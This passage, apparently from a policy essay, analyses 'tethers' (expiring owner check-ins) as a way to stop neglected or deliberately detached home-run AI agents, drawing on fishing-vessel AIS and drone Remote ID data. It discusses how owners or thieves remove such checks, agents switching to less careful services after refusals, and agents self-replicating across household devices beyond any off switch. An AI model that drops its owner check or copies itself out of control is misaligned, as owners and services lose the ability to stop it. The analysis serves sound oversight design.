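The home version is practical only if an ordinary computer can run a good enough model. In August 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, but many of these open models are too large for a gaming card.

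More recent tests suggest a moderate gap between home and data-centre hardware on some benchmarks. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (October 2026) looks for models that score well for the energy they use. On an optimistic version of its score, the reasoning models that qualified on an RTX 5090 gaming card reached 78 to 84, while those that qualified on a server with eight H100 chips reached 86 to 90. The ordinary scores were typically a few points lower.

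Cheaper machines can run useful models too. *OpenJarvis* (2026) lists a $999 Mac Mini and a $599 graphics card that run models of around 8 or 9 billion parameters. A $1,999 machine with 128 GB of memory produced 7 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter model and 43.5 with another model of about the same size. A 4,000-token reply would take about ten minutes with the slower model and a minute and a half with the faster one. Either is fast enough for an agent that runs once an hour.

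The hobbyist's agent also has a fairly easy job. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), a position paper, argues that small models are already good enough for most personal agents, whose work is largely scheduling, summarising and calling other software. It accepts that small models remain well behind in open-ended scientific reasoning and in programming tasks with vague instructions. Her agent writes to record collectors and compares prices, which is closer to the routine work, so a home computer could probably run it for years without an outside model provider.

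Agents that copy themselves would be harder to control. Anthropic warned in October 2026 that small models might soon be able to spread between poorly secured household devices, with no central point for switching them off, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

### Chips already sold and services that don't ask

New chip rules will take years to affect most machines. Petrie's security blocks must be built into a chip during manufacture, so they cannot be added to a card already in a hobbyist's computer. A firmware update might add licences to some data-centre chips, but their owners would have to install it, and smugglers would have a strong reason not to. A chip that works today will probably still run today's open-weight models in five years.

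Services also differ in what they require of customers. If one record shop demands proof of an owner, the agent can try another. If its email provider closes its account, it can look for a provider that requires only a username. Each refusal limits the agent but also sends business to less careful competitors, just as web browsers that failed closed lost users to those that didn't.

Refusal works best where the agent has few alternatives. There are thousands of record shops but only a handful of major card networks, so a rule adopted by one network would cover far more purchases than one adopted by a single shop. An agent can avoid the card networks by using cryptocurrency, but only with sellers who accept it. Sending messages and posting on public websites need no payment, and an agent that does harm that way has many more services to choose from.

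## Do tethers stop neglect but not deliberate detachment?

Expiry and missed check-ins can stop an agent that its owner has forgotten, but whoever controls the machine can usually remove the check. It is therefore tempting to conclude that tethers stop neglect but not deliberate detachment. Neglect here covers both abandonment and the milder case where an owner barely looks at what the agent does. The argument runs as follows:

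1. A neglectful owner does nothing about her agent.
2. A default-stop tether ends an agent's authority unless somebody acts to continue it.
3. So neglected agents stop.
4. Someone who controls an agent's weights and program can remove any check placed there.
5. Anyone who sets out to detach an agent will remove the check.
6. So tethers do not stop deliberate detachers.

### Doubts about the premises

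Neglectful owners often do something, as the operator in the matplotlib case did, and many would probably click a renewal link. A defender of premise 1 can say it only concerns total neglect, but then the argument covers fewer agents than it seems to.

Premise 2 assumes that the agent has a tether. An owner careless enough to forget an agent may never have set up a check-in, so the people who install tethers voluntarily are probably those who need them least. This is a serious problem for any scheme that relies on owners to opt in, but it mostly goes away if the agent program has the tether on by default.

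Premise 4 is hard to dispute for the checks it describes. But email companies and card networks run their own checks, so premise 6 follows only if the agent can do without those companies' services. That is easier for an agent that posts insults than for one that buys expensive recordings.

Contrary to premise 5, people who can detach an agent won't necessarily do so. Most players kept buying games they could have pirated, and somebody who wants to annoy a former friend might give up if detaching an agent took an evening. But detaching one takes much less effort once somebody shares a version without the check. The people who would do the most harm are also likely to be the most persistent, so a tether could stop many people from deliberately detaching agents without preventing much deliberate harm.

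### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose the hobbyist finds her weekly check-ins annoying and switches them off. She has deliberately removed the tether, but she still reads her agent's messages and nothing goes wrong. Two years later she loses interest, and the agent keeps running because of a decision she has forgotten. The program could reduce this risk by resuming check-ins after 90 days unless she switches them off again.

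Resale can detach an agent from its owner without any neglect. If the tether needs the seller's confirmation, the agent will stop soon after the sale, so the buyer has a good reason to remove the check. If the seller hands over the device she uses to confirm, the agent keeps running under her name. Chan and colleagues expect people to hesitate before lending an agent's ID, because a borrower could do lasting damage to its reputation, but a seller who is giving up the hobby may not care. A simple procedure for transferring ownership would give the buyer less reason to remove the check.

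A thief who copies an agent is deliberately detaching it, but the original still has an attentive owner. If both copies use the same credentials, each confirmation the owner sends may also keep the thief's copy running. In that case, until she discovered the theft, she would do better to stop confirming and let both copies stop. Services could avoid this by treating identical copies as separate agents and accepting only one, as Zhu and Wang propose for agents that change their own code.

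An owner who automates her renewals and then dies is no longer attending to the agent, but premise 1 does not fit her case well, because her script is still making the renewals. If the agent runs on a rented server, it will probably stop once her bank closes the account that pays for the server. An agent on her home computer could continue until somebody unplugs the machine.

An agent may copy itself elsewhere without any person having decided to detach it. The copy will stop when the original does unless it drops the original's owner check. Copying, like starting sub-agents, can also multiply a spending limit. Zhu and Wang's system prevents this by dividing what remains of the original's allowance between its successors, but a copy could still post on a website outside the system.

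These cases suggest that whether a default-stop tether works depends on the check itself rather than on anyone's intent. The tether works when nobody has removed the check and nothing is supplying false signs of an owner. This is close to true by definition, so how much tethers help depends on how many loose agents, meaning those that run without an owner in effective control, meet both conditions.

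### Fishing vessels that go silent

No comparable figures exist for agents, but fishing vessels are a partial analogy. Many carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a transmitter that broadcasts the vessel's identity and position and that the crew can switch off. AIS was designed to prevent collisions, but researchers now also use its signals to monitor fishing.

A missing signal does not prove that they did. Interference in crowded waters can block it, as can poor satellite coverage. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to identify the deliberate cases in records from 2017 to 2019. They narrowed down the gaps in four steps:

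1. They left out gaps shorter than 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies too much over short periods.
2. They left out waters within 50 nautical miles of shore, where interference is common and vessels move between land-based and satellite reception.
3. They left out areas where satellites would normally pick up ten or fewer positions per vessel per day.
4. They kept a remaining gap only if satellites had been receiving the vessel well in the 12 hours before it, with a threshold of 14 positions.

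Welch and colleagues' rule was that a vessel had probably switched off its AIS if it had been transmitting clearly and then disappeared for at least half a day. They tested the rule on cases already labelled as deliberate or not, using data from another satellite company. About 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate. Judging by their combined accuracy score, it found only about half of the deliberate gaps, because they had chosen a rule that would make few false accusations.

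The rule identified 55,368 suspected switch-offs by 5,269 vessels in the full records. If 14% of these were false alarms, as in the test, about 7,750 were not deliberate. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one suspected switch-off, but the gaps covered only 3% to 6% of the fleet's time at sea. Crews could have stopped transmitting at any moment, yet they seem to have transmitted most of the time, even allowing for the gaps that the method missed. This counts against premise 5, since people who can cut a tie may not usually do so.

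Switching off AIS is also not always wrong or illegal. Tuna boats often switched it off in areas with pirates. Trawlers near Alaska were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors, and US authorities could still follow them through a separate system that crews may not legally disable. Other switch-offs look suspicious. They were common near the edges of other countries' waters and near refrigerated cargo ships, which collect catches at sea and can help to hide illegal ones. The fishing vessel *Oyang 77* went silent nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it fishing there illegally.

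Welch and colleagues inferred these motives from where the gaps occurred, without asking the crews. With this method, they can distinguish a switched-off transmitter from poor reception fairly well, but they cannot tell whether a captain switched it off to poach or to hide from pirates.

Most unseen fishing activity may not result from deliberate disconnection. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes only 11% to 16% of unseen fishing activity there to intentional switch-offs, and most of the rest to technical problems such as low satellite coverage. These problems resemble lost heartbeats more than neglect, because fishing vessels have crews on board. The vessel studies therefore provide evidence about deliberate disconnection but almost none about abandonment.

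The method could still be useful for agents. Suppose the hobbyist's agent sends an email company proof of an owner every day for months. If the proofs stop but the agent keeps trying to send mail, somebody may have removed the owner check. If the proofs and the attempts to send mail stop together, the tether has probably worked. An outage at the company that relays the proofs could look like removal, so the email company should first check whether proofs from many other agents stopped at the same time.

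### Drones that do not identify themselves

The United States requires most drones to broadcast an identifier, their own position and that of the pilot or take-off point. This system, Remote ID, is meant to be harder to switch off than AIS. According to *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023), the operator must not be able to disable the broadcast, and the equipment must test itself before take-off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delayed enforcement until 16 March 2024. FLYING's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* reports that pilots who break the rule now risk large fines or losing their licence.

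Many drones still lacked Remote ID equipment a year later. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a university study funded by the FAA, gives the agency's figures for April 2025. The equipment appeared on 50% of the 415,095 registrations under the rules for commercial drones and 31% of the 456,169 recreational registrations.

The other half may lack the equipment for reasons other than deliberate evasion. These owners might fly only in the special areas where drones don't need it, might no longer fly, or might never have heard of the rule. Some might also want to avoid being traced. The FAA's figures can't separate these groups because they count registrations instead of flights and don't record reasons.

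Sometimes the manufacturer is at fault. SkySafe, a company that sells drone-tracking services, tested drones from seven manufacturers shortly before the deadline and reported that five would not comply in time. One EXO drone sold as having Remote ID broadcast nothing, so its pilot could have broken the rule without knowing. On some older models from other makers, pilots could turn the signal off in an app, according to DroneDJ (2024). If one of these models was silent, its owner might have been hiding or might never have opened the settings.

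Rupprecht Law, a US practice that specialises in drones, does suggest a cause. It found that 4,612 of the registered aircraft from four manufacturers, or 62%, appeared not to comply. The lawyer who did the count thinks many of the operators are "clueless" about the rules. He may well be right, but he did not survey them.

An earlier study recorded actual flights, though it concerned a different duty, getting permission to fly in controlled airspace. For 30 days in 2019, researchers used a radio sensor to track DJI drones near the airport in Daytona Beach, Florida (General Aviation News, 2020). Aviation Week's *Most Drone Flyers Disregard FAA's System, Study Says* reports that they could link only 19 of 271 flights (7%) to the FAA's authorisation system and concluded that most operators had disregarded it. Flight paths do not show whether pilots knew they needed permission. ASSURE found a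 similar mismatch in newer data and noted that some pilots may have had another kind of authorisation.

The drone evidence shows that a legal duty can leave large gaps in compliance, but not how many of those gaps are deliberate. A study of agents could better distinguish deliberate detachment from neglect by recording whether each agent came with a tether, whether somebody switched the tether off, and whether the owner still answered messages.

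### What the proportions would mean

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 loose agents are neglected and 100 are deliberately detached. Tethers prevent 90% of the neglected cases and 10% of the deliberate ones, which leaves 90 of each. The number of loose agents has fallen by 82%, to 180, and half of those were deliberately detached.

The effect on harm may be much smaller. If each neglected agent does one unit of harm and each detached agent does k units, the share of harm prevented is

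(0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 100 × k) / (900 + 100 × k)

With k = 20, total harm falls from 2,900 units to 1,890, or by about 35%.

| Harm from a deliberate case, compared with a neglected one | Total harm prevented | Share of the remaining harm that is deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 82% | 50% |
| 9 times | 50% | 90% |
| 20 times | 35% | 95% |
| 100 times | 17% | 99% |

A report that tethers had removed four fifths of loose agents would thus be accurate but could badly mislead anyone worried about serious harm. Tethers would still be useful even though most of the remaining harm is deliberate, because they would have prevented 1,010 units of harm, 810 of them from neglected agents.

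If each deliberate case does 20 times the harm of a neglected one, stopping another 10% of deliberate cases would prevent 200 units of harm, while stopping the last 10% of neglected cases would prevent 90. So once tethers handle most neglect, further work on deliberate detachment is worth more, unless it costs over twice as much for the same 10-point reduction.

Owners who find a tether irritating might switch it off, which would reduce these gains. Suppose 200 of the 900 neglectful owners had switched off their check-ins before losing interest. Tethers would then stop 90% of the other 700 owners' agents, leaving 270 neglected agents instead of 90, and total harm would fall by only 29%.

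This analysis treats neglected and deliberately detached agents as fixed groups, but a thief or a stranger might take over a neglected agent and use it deliberately, as whoever acquired PlugX's old address could have done. If that happened often, stopping neglected agents would also prevent some of the worst cases, and the table would understate the value of tethers.

### Requiring tethers of everyone

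A government could require every agent to have a tether. This would cover careless owners who would never choose one themselves, and it would give services a clear reason to refuse agents without one. But nobody could easily inspect agents on home computers, and judging by the drone figures, many owners would probably not comply even if they weren't trying to hide.

Tethers would mostly burden people who were doing nothing wrong. If 100,000 attentive owners (again an invented number) had to answer weekly check-ins, they would get over five million prompts a year. At the false-stop rate of 0.6% calculated earlier for a three-miss limit, about 600 of them would also lose a working agent, compared with the 820 loose agents that tethers prevented in the example. Chan and colleagues doubt that even requiring IDs for all agents would be justified, given the burdens and privacy risks, and check-ins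 demand more of owners than IDs do.

The law could instead deny agents some of the benefits of acting without an owner. Under the proposal by Arbel and colleagues, an A-corp's action would have no legal effect without its digital certificate. If the same rule applied to tethers, an agent without a current owner could not make a binding purchase, and record shops would want to check that an agent had an owner before shipping anything. The rule would do little about harassment, because an insult does harm whether or not the law recognises it.

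### Making tethers the default in agent software

Developers could ship agent programs with a tether switched on and let owners turn it off. This addresses the weakness in premise 2, since careless owners tend to keep the default settings. Data on drones provide some support. Of the commercial registrations with Remote ID equipment, 81% had it built in by the manufacturer and only 19% used an add-on module. By Rupprecht Law's count, apparently just 0.39% of operators had fitted a module where the manufacturer provided nothing. The comparison is not a clean test of defaults, because many people buy new drones, but it gives little reason to expect owners to add tethers themselves.

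Web encryption is a more encouraging precedent. Chan and colleagues point out that it became normal without central enforcement because browsers, search engines and other organisations pushed for it. They suggest that people who run their own agents could get IDs from a service like Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of website certificates. Automation is helpful for an ID, but automating the owner's confirmation as well would defeat the tether. The software should handle all of the setup and leave only the confirmation to the owner.

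The main difficulty is commercial, because a developer whose agents never stop to ask for confirmation may attract customers from one whose agents do. Confirmation prompts would have to be rare, perhaps monthly for an agent that only reads web pages, and several large agent programs might have to adopt the default together. The default would also do almost nothing to stop people who detach their agents deliberately, since they could switch it off in seconds.

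### Requiring them only for money, critical systems or contact with people

A narrower rule would apply only where mistakes could do serious damage. Banks could demand proof of a current owner before an agent makes a large payment, and power companies could do so before an agent changes any equipment. Because the bank or power company would run these checks on its own computers, they could stop some detached agents as well as neglected ones. Most owners would not have to provide this proof, since an agent that only summarises the news, for example, would never need it.

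A rule limited to money and critical systems would not have covered the agent in the matplotlib case, which only submitted code and published a blog post. Extending the rule to telephone networks and online messaging, where Chan and colleagues also see a use for IDs, would cover more of the harm the hobbyist's agent could do. But it would affect many more agents, and some could move to less strict messaging companies.

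The rule would also miss agents that pass for human customers. Chan and colleagues suggest catching some of them by restricting visitors who show no ID and fail a test meant to distinguish humans from software. They regard such tests as a stopgap, since software keeps getting better at passing them. Slowing service for everyone who shows no proof would be harder to evade, but it would also affect human customers.

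### Spending the effort elsewhere

Someone who cares mostly about the worst cases might spend the money on catching thieves, securing the services that agents attack or keeping dangerous abilities out of open weights instead of on tethers. In the example with k = 20, a programme would have to raise the share of deliberate cases prevented from 10% to about 50% to prevent as much harm as tethers do by stopping neglect. Nothing in the record of cracking or fine-tuning suggests that tethers could achieve this. Better defences at the services under attack might, and they would work whether or not an agent had an owner.

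This is a strong argument against an expensive universal scheme, but a weaker one against a default in agent software, which a developer might build in a few weeks and which could prevent most cases of neglect. The two approaches compete mostly when they need the same government money or attention. A regulator with a small staff would probably do better to enforce checks on large payments and critical systems than to pursue hobbyists who have switched off a monthly reminder.
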